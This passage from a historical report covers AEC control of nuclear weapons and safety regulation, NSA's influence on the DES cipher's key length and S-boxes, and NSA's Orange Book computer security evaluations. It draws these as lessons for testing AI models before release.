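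The decision reached Truman on 21 July, a few weeks after the Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin. Wellerstein (2025) reconstructs the meeting in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, largely from Lilienthal's diary. Defense Secretary James Forrestal argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that those who would use a weapon had to know it well. He also argued that the military could store the bombs closer to where it would need them, and that its experience would improve later designs. Lilienthal repeated the technical objections but mainly argued that the bomb raised a question of national principle that only the president could settle.

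Truman said of the atomic bomb, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon", because it would kill women, children and unarmed people. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, complained that 98 per cent of atomic energy money was going on weapons. He said this made no sense if the country was not going to use them.

The diary was kept by the winning side and may be biased, but Forrestal's own note, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), supports its main point. Forrestal recorded Truman saying that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he intended to keep it. Truman refused the transfer, and in a letter that Forrestal received in August he gave reasons including public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, and the state of the world. Forrestal understood that Truman might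 reconsider after the November election.

In September 1948 Truman tacitly approved a secret policy paper, NSC-30, which reserved the decision to use atomic weapons to the president. The president would keep that power no matter who held the bombs.

In practice, soldiers were already doing most of the custody work. The AEC did not have the staff to look after its stockpile, and from June 1949 military technicians inspected and maintained the weapons under AEC supervision. At one storage site, code-named Baker, the Department of Defense counted 11 AEC employees and about 500 military personnel, of whom some 200 were guards. The AEC still had legal control, but it could no longer argue that the military lacked the skill to look after the weapons.

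They then gave up possession in small steps. The bombs of the time came in two parts. One was a casing with explosives and electronics, and the other was a small nuclear core that a crew could insert shortly before use. The AEC could let the military store the casings overseas while it kept the cores at home. The main steps, according to the Department of Defense and Wellerstein, were these:

| Date | What the president approved |
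|---|---|
| June 1950 | 90 bomb assemblies without cores, for training |
| Summer 1950 | Assemblies without cores for Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier |
| April 1951 | A small number of cores, for bombs on Guam |
| September 1952 | In principle, military custody of all weapons overseas and as many at home as readiness required |
| June 1953 | Cores to match the assemblies already at sea or on territory under sole US control |
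| April 1956 | Automatic transfer of the remaining stockpile in a defence emergency |
| 1959 | Full military custody of all weapons dispersed to the forces, including the most powerful |

The AEC often had little influence over these decisions. When its new chairman, Gordon Dean, found out in April 1951 that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for nuclear cores, he telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided to approve the transfer. By then at least one member of the AEC thought its custody was "an empty concept".

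The commission was also becoming less willing to object. In December 1954 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, recommended that it keep custody of the weapons it dispersed to military bases, but the commission sided with the secretary of defense. It resisted handing over the far more powerful thermonuclear weapons and for a time kept those above a certain size, but in 1956 it agreed that military officers could serve as its "custodians" for them. In 1961, *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* gave the White House a summary of the AEC's own history of the dispute. According to the summary, any concerted effort to invoke civilian control ended in the spring of 1956, and presidential directives for 1960 and 1961 left the AEC with less than a tenth of the stockpile.

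### Did the AEC restrain the military?

The best evidence that civilian control restrained the military is Truman's refusal to hand over atomic bombs to the armed forces during the Berlin crisis in 1948, which left their bombers in Europe without any. Wellerstein thinks the AEC fostered a very different attitude to nuclear weapons from that of the military commanders, and that Truman and Lilienthal were right to treat the bomb as special. He suspects that a more cavalier approach could have led to disaster in Europe or Asia.

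But the president may deserve most of the credit. The day after the Nagasaki bombing, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be used without his approval. The army held all the bombs at the time, and it obeyed. Truman could presumably have given the same order in 1948 even if the military had held the weapons. The AEC made his refusal easier by providing a safe place to keep the bombs and technical reasons to keep them there, but it could not have refused the military on its own.

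The commission had even less effect on how many bombs the country built. In 1949 the military demanded a large increase in production. Lilienthal objected that the AEC had seen no evidence to support it, but Truman approved the increase. That October, the AEC's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed, but Truman ordered work to go ahead in January 1950. The stockpile grew from about 1,000 weapons in 1953 to about 18,000 in 1961, and a civilian agency made all of them. The AEC's main customer was the military, which decided what weapons it needed, and the AEC's job was to supply them.

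The Act, then, arguably changed little about production except the name of the agency in charge. The distinction between civilian and military control was also less clear than it had seemed in 1946. A 1947 law put the armed forces under a civilian secretary of defense who could not have been a regular officer within the previous ten years, so the Department of Defense could reasonably argue that it was under civilian control too. And Strauss, a civilian AEC commissioner, was a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb.

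Changes in technology and strategy partly explain the AEC's retreat from custody. Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, delay became more dangerous, and newer weapons had sealed cores that nobody could store separately. Wellerstein cautions against overstating the role of these designs, because engineers could have built weapons to suit civilian custody if that had still been a government priority.

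*Guarding the guardians*, a study by the political scientist Peter Feaver, describes a shift from "assertive" civilian control in the 1940s to "delegative" control between 1953 and 1958, then a revival of assertive control from 1959. Congress played a large part in that revival. In 1960, members of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy objected to the arrangements in Europe, where allied aircraft stood ready with American bombs. The Pentagon argued that the United States kept custody as long as nobody could take a weapon without using force. Representative Chet Holifield thought this could be true of an aircraft on the ground, but not of one in the air.

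Committee members visited the European bases late that year with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, and saw how little protection a single American guard could provide. Engineers at the AEC's weapons laboratories then developed a lock that kept a bomb from working until someone entered a code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe. By then the AEC held few bombs, but it still employed the people who knew how they worked. Their knowledge gave civilians a form of control that did not depend on who guarded the bombs.

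### Promoter and regulator

The AEC's worst failures concerned public safety. In 1954, a new Atomic Energy Act let private companies build and own reactors under AEC licences. The commission now had to make weapons, encourage a nuclear power industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. It remained the main federal agency for nuclear safety until 1975, according to a history of early regulation that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) reprinted.

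There were practical reasons for the AEC to both promote and regulate reactors. Almost everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors, so a separate regulator would have had trouble finding staff. Few people knew what a safe commercial reactor should look like, because nobody had yet run one for long. But Congress judged the AEC by how many reactors got built, which gave the agency an obvious reason to be lenient.

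The conflict appeared within two years. In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's own committee of safety experts found too little evidence that the reactor could operate there without danger to the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and refused to publish the committee's report. In 1957 Congress made the committee permanent and required it to report publicly on each licence application. The Detroit reactor had an accident in 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some fuel melted, but no significant radiation escaped the plant.

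The AEC also withheld estimates of how many people a reactor accident could kill. A study it published in 1957 put the worst case at 3,400 deaths. An update in 1964 and 1965, for larger reactors, produced estimates of up to 45,000 deaths. The commission decided not to publish the new estimates, and the working papers became public only in 1973, when critics threatened to sue.

### Fallout

The AEC tested nuclear weapons and told the public how dangerous the tests were. From 1951 it exploded bombs in the Nevada desert, and the wind carried radioactive dust, or fallout, over farms and towns. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific was far more powerful than expected. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Strauss told reporters that the islanders had looked "well and happy".

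The AEC mainly argued that fallout gave most Americans a smaller dose of radiation than natural sources and medical X-rays did. Critics such as the chemist Linus Pauling replied that even a tiny extra risk would cause many cancers and birth defects if it applied to the whole world's population. Both could be right, because the AEC was describing the risk to an average person while the critics were adding up the harm to everyone. In public, however, the AEC often went from saying the risk was small to saying there was no danger.

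The AEC also overlooked an important way for fallout to reach people. Radioactive iodine settled on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in the thyroid glands of children who drank it. Harold Knapp, a scientist at the AEC, calculated in 1962 that some children near the Nevada site could have received very high doses. Colleagues objected to publishing his paper, and it appeared the following year only after an internal dispute. Researchers later used a 1997 National Cancer Institute study of iodine doses across the country to estimate that the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000.

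President Eisenhower removed part of the conflict in 1959 by creating a separate Federal Radiation Council to advise on exposure limits. The AEC was a member but no longer took the lead in setting national standards. Most atmospheric testing ended with the treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in 1963.

### Gofman and Tamplin

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at the AEC's Livermore laboratory in California, where the commission had asked Gofman to study the health effects of radiation. In 1969 they estimated that if everyone in the United States received the average dose that federal guidelines allowed, 170 millirems a year on top of natural radiation, there would be 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year. They later raised the figure to 32,000, and they called for a tenfold cut in the limit.

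The AEC replied that nuclear plants released only a small fraction of what the rules permitted, so the whole population could never receive such a dose. It also argued that Gofman and Tamplin had no good grounds for using data on people who had received high doses, such as Hiroshima survivors, to estimate the effects of low ones. Gofman and Tamplin answered that if the industry did not need such a high limit, the government could lower it at no great cost.

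In 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the permitted dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. That was well below what Gofman and Tamplin had claimed, but the committee agreed with them that the limit was unnecessarily high. The AEC had already proposed in 1971 designing plants to keep their neighbours' exposure to about a hundredth of the existing limits.

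The AEC had therefore accepted much of the case for stricter rules while treating Gofman and Tamplin as a nuisance. Tamplin lost most of his research staff, and Gofman left his research post at Livermore in 1973 after the AEC withdrew support for his work. The laboratory gave other explanations for the cuts, but any employee thinking of criticising the AEC could see what had happened to the two men. The agency paid for much of the country's research on radiation and health, so it could influence what its critics were able to find out.

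### Emergency core cooling

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small early reactors, engineers could rely on the containment building to hold the radioactivity even if that system failed. An AEC task force concluded in 1967 that the much larger plants then on order might not be able to contain a molten core, which meant the emergency system had to work.

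In 1970 and 1971, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model with an electrically heated core. Most of the water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model was crude, so the result did not prove that the system would fail in a real plant. But the AEC had been licensing reactors based on calculations that the experiment contradicted.

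The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued interim rules on reactor cooling systems in June 1971 and opened hearings on them in January 1972. Manufacturers argued that the rules were already stricter than necessary. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that nobody could reliably predict how the cooling system would behave. Its strongest evidence came from the AEC's own experts, several of whom testified that they shared these doubts or that their superiors had discouraged them from speaking out. At the time, the AEC division that developed new reactors also controlled the money for safety research, and it was spending heavily on a new type of reactor it wanted to build.

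The hearings ended in 1973 after more than 22,000 pages of testimony. That December the commission tightened the rules, lowering the temperature limit for the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. From 1978, tests on a small working reactor in Idaho showed that the emergency cooling water did reach the core and that temperatures stayed well below the cautious predictions.

The AEC thus turned out to be largely right about the equipment, but its critics were right that it did not yet have the evidence to be so confident. It also discouraged its own specialists from saying so, which gave the public good reason to doubt its assurances.

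### The split of 1974

The AEC had tried to manage its conflict of interest from within. In 1961 it separated its regulatory staff from the staff who promoted nuclear power, but both still answered to the same commissioners. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told the industry that fighting its political battles was not the AEC's job. In 1973 his successor, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from the reactor developers.

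By then Congress had several reasons to break up the agency. Critics wanted an independent regulator. The Nixon administration wanted a single body for energy research, especially after the oil embargo of 1973, and the industry hoped a separate regulator would issue licences faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected civilian plants, while the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over research, promoting nuclear power and producing weapons. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, so a civilian department still designs and builds the country's nuclear warheads.

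The law gave the new regulator one main duty, but most of its staff came from the AEC and kept their old habits. In March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania after operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The presidential commission that investigated the accident reported that, more than four years after the split, some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the regulator.

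## What did NSA do to the Data Encryption Standard?

In the early 1970s, the National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST) set out to create a public cipher. Unlike the AEC, which employed people who understood reactors, NBS had hardly anyone who could judge a cipher, so it asked NSA for help. NSA persuaded the cipher's designers at IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trial and error. It also advised on a set of tables inside the cipher and asked IBM to keep the reasons for their design secret. The tables made the cipher stronger, but for about 15 years many outsiders suspected that NSA had used them to sabotage it.

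### Ciphers, keys and S-boxes

A cipher is a procedure for encrypting messages with a key, which in modern ciphers is a string of bits (0s and 1s). The procedure can be public as long as the key stays secret. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which NBS adopted in 1977, uses the same 56-bit key to encrypt and decrypt a message.

Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers of DES, describes the procedure in detail in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. DES takes 64 bits of the message at a time and splits them into two halves. It mixes one half with some of the key's bits, uses the result to alter the other half, and then swaps the halves. It does this 16 times. To mix two bits, DES compares them and writes 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

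The protection comes from eight substitution tables, called S-boxes. Without them, the cipher would only mix bits, and anyone could work backwards with simple algebra. Each S-box replaces six bits with four. The first, for example, turns 000000 into 1110 and 000010 into 0100, so in this case changing one input bit changes two output bits. After 16 rounds, every bit of the scrambled message depends on every bit of the original and of the key.

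The cipher's strength therefore depends heavily on what is in the tables. A designer could leave a mathematical shortcut in them through carelessness, or on purpose as a backdoor, which people in the 1970s called a trap door.

### NBS turns to NSA

The Brooks Act of 1965 gave NBS the job of setting standards for federal computers. Ruth Davis, who ran its computer institute, concluded that government agencies needed a common way to encrypt unclassified data. Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977) recorded in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* that NBS could find fewer than 50 people researching cryptography outside NSA, about 35 of them in universities. Only four or five colleges seemed to teach the subject, at an elementary level.

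In May 1973 NBS publicly asked for ciphers but received nothing it could use. It asked again in August 1974, and IBM submitted a design. IBM already had a cipher called Lucifer, which its researcher Horst Feistel had developed. After Lloyds Bank asked in 1971 about protecting cash machines, IBM set up a group under Walter Tuchman to develop encryption for banks.

By then NSA was doing more than evaluating ciphers. The agency's declassified history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), reports that a senior NSA official discovered that Tuchman was modifying Lucifer, and that NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work on it jointly. It also reports that NSA had started on a cipher of its own when the first call failed. Dickie George, an NSA official who had helped evaluate DES, told a conference in 2011 that the agency decided early not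 to submit a cipher because people would not trust it (*NSA reveals its secret*, Route Fifty, 2011). Both accounts could be true if NSA began a design but did not submit it.

NSA's dual mission put it in an awkward position. Whitfield Diffie, then a young cryptographer at Stanford, realized this in 1974 when a colleague told him about the plan over dinner. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls reasoning that NSA would not want a strong national standard, because it might be unable to read the messages, but that if it endorsed a weak one and somebody found out, it would get "a terrible black eye".

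NSA's officials were having much the same argument. Johnson reports that the decision to help NBS was "hardly unanimous". Some thought it more important to protect American communications than to read other people's. Once NSA had decided to take part, its officials discussed how to limit the damage to its codebreaking. A single influential standard was appealing partly because it might drive out competing ciphers and leave NSA with fewer to worry about.

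### How NSA and IBM settled on 56 bits

NSA also wanted a short key. In the copy of Johnson's history that NSA released in 2007, a censor has blacked out the opening positions and left only the compromise, 56 bits. Wikipedia's article *Data Encryption Standard* quotes a fuller release, in which NSA tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, but Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* gives the key in IBM's original submission as 112 bits. Either way, the final key was shorter than IBM's design had allowed and longer than NSA had wanted.

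A few bits matter a great deal, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16. Imagine a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It tests 10^12 keys a second, so it needs about 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours, to try them all. On average it finds the right one halfway through. The same machine would take the following times with other keys:

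| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10^14 | Just under 5 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 7 months |
| 112 bits | 5.2 × 10^33 | More than 160 trillion years |

When NBS published the proposed standard in March 1975, Diffie saw that the key was rather short. He first guessed that a $650 million machine could break DES in a week. He and Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, then refined the design, and in a June 1977 paper they estimated that a $20 million machine could break DES in a day. NSA was one of the few organisations that could spend that much on reading other people's messages.

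Others thought this was much too optimistic. Tuchman said that a machine able to find a key a day would cost about $200 million, would probably not work, and would never be built. An NBS workshop in August 1976 produced an estimate of at least $72 million for a machine that might be ready in 1990. NBS officials said that a search on their existing computers would take 17,000 years, but the critics were talking about a machine designed for the job. In 1981 Diffie himself raised his estimate to $50 million and a two-day search.

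Hellman's better argument was that the cost of computing was falling tenfold every five years, so a company or a criminal gang would eventually be able to afford a machine that only a government could afford in 1977. NBS replied that it would review the standard every five years. The critics answered that some data would have to stay secret for longer than that, and that a widely used cipher would be hard to replace.

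There were practical reasons to leave the key at 56 bits. An NBS official reported that Motorola expected that making its chip 10 per cent more complex would delay production by about two years. In September 1976, experts invited by NBS to a second workshop concluded that 56 bits was adequate for business, that 64 would have been better and that 48, the length NSA had originally asked for, was too short for most purposes.

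Robert Morris of Bell Labs was fairly comfortable with DES. He thought it would hold against attackers who wanted money but not against those with political or military aims, which would include foreign intelligence services and NSA.

### The secret of the S-boxes

The September workshop brought together 42 people from government, industry and universities. They spent much of their time on the S-boxes. A participant from Bell Labs noticed that the tables looked constructed rather than random, and Tuchman confirmed that IBM had chosen them deliberately to make the cipher stronger, but he would not explain how. He said that when IBM applied for permission to export the cipher, it discovered that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles", and that NSA had asked it not to reveal them. NSA had also asked IBM not to discuss the attacks it had tried on DES without success.

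This annoyed even some people who liked the cipher. Morris said he was shocked by the reluctance to discuss the S-boxes. John Scantlin, whose company was considering DES to protect large transfers of money, said his staff knew how the cipher worked but not why. They had found a way to halve the time for an exhaustive search, and the longer they studied the S-boxes, the more uneasy they became about a possible trap door. Hellman said that NSA had a vested interest in a weak standard and that he had information that the agency had set the key size.

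The chairman, Julian Bigelow of the Institute for Advanced Study, called the idea of a trap door foolish. An NBS official said it was improper to assume wrongdoing without evidence and invited the critics to show what was wrong with the tables. They could not, and nobody at the workshop found an attack much better than trying every key. IBM said it had found none in 17 person-years of work. The consensus was to adopt the standard and keep studying it. Even Hellman was willing to agree that DES was probably the best standard available at the time, although he wanted the secret material published.

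Some participants thought random tables would be safer because nobody could have hidden anything in them. The historian David Kahn asked why IBM did not pick the S-boxes out of a hat. This was a sensible suggestion for people who could not check the designer's motives, but random tables would have made DES much weaker, for a reason the IBM team knew but could not tell them.

### The Senate inquiry of 1978

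The argument reached the newspapers, and in late 1977 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began to investigate. Its staff interviewed people from NSA, NBS, IBM and other organisations, and read more than 200 pages of documents. The full study was classified, but the committee published its conclusions the following April in its *Unclassified Summary* (1978).

The committee found that NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" in developing the S-boxes. It also found that NSA had not tampered with the design, and that IBM had invented the cipher and made all the relevant decisions. NSA had certified that, as far as it knew, the cipher had no mathematical weaknesses, and had recommended that the Federal Reserve use it to transfer funds. This recommendation is some evidence of good faith, because a flaw in the system for moving the country's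 money would have hurt the United States.

The committee's staff had access to classified papers and could find out who had talked to whom, and the finding about the key confirmed part of what Hellman had alleged. But the committee's statement that NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" was incomplete. It left out that NSA had pushed for an even shorter key of 48 bits, and that NSA officials had discussed how to limit the damage to their codebreaking.

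The committee acknowledged that it could not settle how long a search for a key would take. It reported that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES was more than adequate for at least five to ten years. The forecast was reasonable, but DES was still a federal standard more than 20 years later.

The committee also could not give outsiders a way to check its verdict that NSA had not planted a weakness in the S-boxes, because the reasons for the design stayed secret. Readers who distrusted NSA had to trust the senators, who had no independent cryptographers with access to the secret and so relied largely on the word of NSA and IBM. Johnson calls the result a "clean bill of health" for NSA, but admits that it hardly quieted the academics.

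### What the S-boxes were for

The explanation came from two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who in 1990 published a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the scrambled versions of two messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference through the cipher. This works without knowing the key, because DES mixes the same key bits into both messages' bits before they enter an S-box. Comparing the two results cancels the key bits and leaves only the difference between the messages' bits, which the attacker already knows.

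The difference between the S-box's outputs is less certain, but some differences are more likely than others. In Coppersmith's example from the first S-box, 32 pairs of inputs differ by the pattern 110100. Their outputs show only eight of the 16 possible differences, and eight of the 32 pairs produce the same one. An even spread would have two pairs for each difference. An attacker can follow the most likely differences from round to round and, with enough pairs of messages, work out the key.

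Biham and Shamir's attack on the whole of DES needed about 2^47 messages of the attacker's choosing. This is far fewer than the 2^56 possible keys, so the attack counted as a mathematical success. But it was useless in practice, because the attacker would have to get the victim's own machine to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of chosen text. DES also resisted the attack far better than it would have with random S-boxes, according to Wikipedia's *Data Encryption Standard*.

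Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that this was deliberate. The IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, when they called it the "T attack", and designed the S-boxes to resist it. One rule was that no input difference could lead to the same output difference in more than eight of the 32 pairs, so the attacker's guess at each S-box is right at most a quarter of the time. Other rules made the differences spread through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. Biham and Shamir had to follow them through 12 rounds, or about 19 S-boxes. If the guesses are roughly independent, the chance that all of them are right is at most one in 4^19, or about one in 275 billion.

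Coppersmith wrote that IBM, after discussions with NSA, had kept the rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. The United States would then have lost an advantage over other countries. Coppersmith had helped design the S-boxes and admitted he had strong opinions about them, but his account does not depend on his word alone. Anyone can check that the published tables follow his rules, and Biham and Shamir had no connection with the design.

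It is still unclear how much of this was NSA's doing. Tuchman said in 1976 that the published cipher was exactly what IBM had submitted. *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history by NIST, which inherited the cipher, reports that NSA recommended several changes and that IBM altered the S-boxes to improve security. George went further in 2011, saying, "We had to change the S-boxes." IBM may have made the changes itself, on NSA's advice, before submitting the final version, which would fit most of these statements. All the accounts agree that the changes strengthened the cipher.

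The S-boxes protected less well against linear cryptanalysis, which the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993, than against Biham and Shamir's attack. Linear cryptanalysis looks for sets of message bits, scrambled bits and key bits that add up to an even number slightly more or less than half the time. With enough examples, this small bias reveals parts of the key. One of IBM's rules kept any single output bit of an S-box from being too close to a sum of its input bits, but the rule did not cover the combinations of several output bits that Matsui used. His attack needs about nine trillion (2^43) messages. The attacker has to know their contents but does not have to choose them, which makes the attack somewhat more practical than Biham and Shamir's. Trying every key was still the easier way to break DES.

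### The $250,000 machine

By the 1990s, finding a DES key was getting cheap. In 1993 Michael Wiener, an engineer at a Canadian telecommunications laboratory, designed a machine that he estimated would cost under a million dollars and find a key every three hours. As far as the public knew, nobody built it. In 1997 volunteers using computers across the internet found a DES key in five months, and in early 1998 another group found one in 39 days.

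US officials were still claiming that breaking a single message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to prove them wrong. EFF says this took less than a year and less than $250,000, most of it spent on one-off research and design. On 15 July 1998, after 56 hours of searching, the machine found the key to a test message. Its more than 37,000 search units tested 92 billion keys a second, according to Rambus, which later bought the firm of the machine's main designer.

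The designers were a little lucky, because 56 hours at that speed is enough to search only about a quarter of the keys. A full search would take nine days, and NIST gives the average as about four and a half. EFF's machine cost about an eightieth as much as the one Diffie and Hellman had proposed in 1977 and ran at about an eleventh of the speed. It showed they had been right that 56-bit keys would become vulnerable to exhaustive search, but it doesn't prove that their $20 million estimate was right in 1977, since chips had improved enormously in the 21 years between. By 1998, American banks relied on DES for almost all their electronic transactions.

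The remedy was to run DES three times on each block of the message with two or three different keys, which makes the effective key at least 112 bits long. According to NIST's history, NBS and Tuchman knew of this option in the 1970s, but NBS did not stress it when answering its critics. Its success is also good evidence that the S-boxes are sound, because a longer key would help little if they had a hidden flaw.

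So NSA helped make DES strong against mathematical shortcuts but weak against a sufficiently expensive machine. George said that the agency had wanted the cipher to be as strong as possible, but this is hard to reconcile with its request for 48 bits. The agency more likely wanted to serve both of its missions, by giving banks and government offices a cipher that ordinary thieves could not break while keeping some hope of breaking it itself by spending a lot of money. It is not publicly known whether NSA built a machine to do so in the early years.

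Outsiders could see the danger of the short key from the day NBS published the design, because they only had to count the keys. They had no such test for the S-boxes. Many of them therefore suspected sabotage in the part of the cipher that the secret advice had made stronger, and it took 15 years for anyone to publish the mathematics that showed otherwise. (NSA did put a backdoor into a later standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, so the suspicion was not absurd.)

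They could discover the truth only because NBS had insisted on publishing the whole cipher. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that the first academic cryptographers began their careers by trying to break DES or to understand what NSA had changed. George thought NSA had also benefited from their work, although it ended the agency's monopoly. When NIST wanted a successor to DES in 1997, there were enough academic cryptographers to hold an open competition.

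## What happened when NSA tested commercial computers and reviewed research?

With DES, NSA helped to shape a single cipher. In 1981 it took on two continuing jobs that more closely resemble testing AI models before release. It opened a centre to rate the security of commercial computers, and it began inviting researchers to send it their cryptography papers before publication. Both schemes were voluntary. The computer ratings often arrived after a newer product had replaced the one tested, and few customers insisted on them. NSA rarely objected to a paper, but the review depended on authors who were free to ignore it.

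### Why NSA got the computer security centre

By 1970 many people could use one computer at the same time from separate terminals. The US armed forces wanted such machines to hold secret files that users without a security clearance could not open. A Defense Department task force had concluded that existing technology could not do this safely, so the military spent much of the 1970s paying contractors to develop computers that could. The most ambitious of these projects lost its funding in 1976 (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*).

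Stephen Walker, a Defense Department official, then proposed that the government instead publish its requirements, let manufacturers design ordinary commercial products to meet them, and check the results. Walker wanted to put the testers in the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency that had just adopted DES. He later recalled that when he told NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, about this plan, Inman pounded his desk and said he would go to the president to stop it.

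Inman was willing to have the centre inside NSA, and it opened there in 1981. Walker won one concession, that the centre would be separate from the part of NSA that protected government communications. That part was used to telling contractors exactly what to build and requiring their staff to have clearances. Walker thought a tester of commercial products would have to persuade companies instead.

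### The rating classes

In August 1983 the centre published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which everyone called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. It sorted products into seven classes. The lowest, D, was for products with little or no protection, and the highest was A1. Lipner's figures for completed evaluations include repeat evaluations of new versions of the same product:

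| Class | What it required | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who opens their files | 1 |
| C2 | The same, with individual logins and a record of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on files, which the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | A design based on a formal model of security, and relatively resistant to attack | 6 |
| B3 | A design highly resistant to attack | 5 |
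| A1 | The same functions as B3, with mathematical proof that the design fits the security model | 4 |

The biggest step was from C2 to B1. In a C2 system, the owner of a file could share it with anyone. A B1 system had to stop secret information from reaching an uncleared user even if the owner wanted to share it. It also had to prevent programs from copying secret information into files that less trusted users could read, because a spy might hide instructions to do this in a program that seemed useful.

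Each class combined security features with evidence that they worked. The evidence was often indirect, because nobody could test every way of using a large operating system. *Computers at Risk* (1991), a study by an expert committee of the National Research Council, gave the example of two identical products. If cleared staff had developed one in a guarded building and documented everything, it would probably get a much higher assurance rating than the other, even though it would be no harder to break into.

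A manufacturer submitted a finished or nearly finished product for a particular class. A team of government employees and specialists from government-funded research organisations studied its design, documentation and test results. If the team was satisfied, the centre added the product to a public list of evaluated products. A separate procedure let manufacturers keep a rating when they released a new version.

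### Why manufacturers complained

IBM was one of the first manufacturers to learn that it was wrong about how to meet the criteria, even though manufacturers had helped to develop them. A 1982 draft had named RACF, IBM's security software for mainframes, as an example of a C2 product, but in 1984 the centre rated it only C1. RACF did not prevent new files from containing data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought preventing this would slow the computer too much, although a competitor's product did it and got a C2.

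That requirement was clear from the text, but others were not, and manufacturers and evaluators spent years debating them in an online forum that eventually had more than 2,500 entries. They disagreed, for example, about whether the rules covered messages between programs or applied to operators who could walk up to the machine. One 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began demanding detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book had asked for very little design documentation for them. Lipner reports that manufacturers hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were of no use to the engineers.

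The evaluators had a reasonable case, because they could hardly judge a system they did not understand. But many of them were recent graduates who had never built a complex system, which slowed the evaluations. A member of the centre's staff told the National Research Council's committee, "We don't speed things up." By 1990 the centre was completing only about five evaluations a year.

Manufacturers typically took three to six years to develop and release a product, and the evaluation tended to come late in that period. *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of a National Academies report, describes the case of Sybase, a company that began developing a secure database in 1985 and released it in February 1990. The centre had not yet finished its criteria for databases, and would need at least six months after finishing them to reach an opinion. The Air Force had already chosen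 the product for a system that tracked its transport aircraft.

The Orange Book's classes were for standalone computers, according to *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Schaefer, who contributed to the Orange Book. By 1990 customers were connecting their computers to networks, but none of the rated products included network software, and adding it formally invalidated the rating. As late as 1996, Microsoft's Windows NT had a C2 rating that applied only if the machine was not on a network and its floppy disk drives were disabled.

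### Why few customers wanted the ratings

The centre expected manufacturers to start with C2 and seek higher ratings as demand grew. By October 1990 it had rated 20 systems, only three of them above B1. Digital Equipment had spent most of the 1980s on an operating system for the A1 class and had tested it with customers, but cancelled it in 1990 because too few people would buy it. Lipner, the manager who made that decision, had also reviewed drafts of the Orange Book.

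Demand was weak partly because government agencies did not insist on ratings. The committee looked at 30 federal invitations from 1989 to bid for computer contracts. Only 13 required products to meet standards from NSA's centre or NIST, and five included no security requirements. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because nobody sold one that met it.

NSA's main clients handled classified documents, and the agency designed the Orange Book to suit them by keeping secrets from leaking. Commercial customers mostly had different worries; a bank, for example, is usually more concerned about someone altering its records. Researchers had proposed a security model for this purpose, but the National Research Council pointed out that a product built to follow it might not qualify for an Orange Book rating.

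The government also restricted exports of B3 and A1 systems. The restrictions made some sense for NSA, which wanted to keep reading foreign governments' files, but they discouraged manufacturers from building the products that NSA's own centre was asking for. This is a clear example of NSA's dual mission interfering with its testing.

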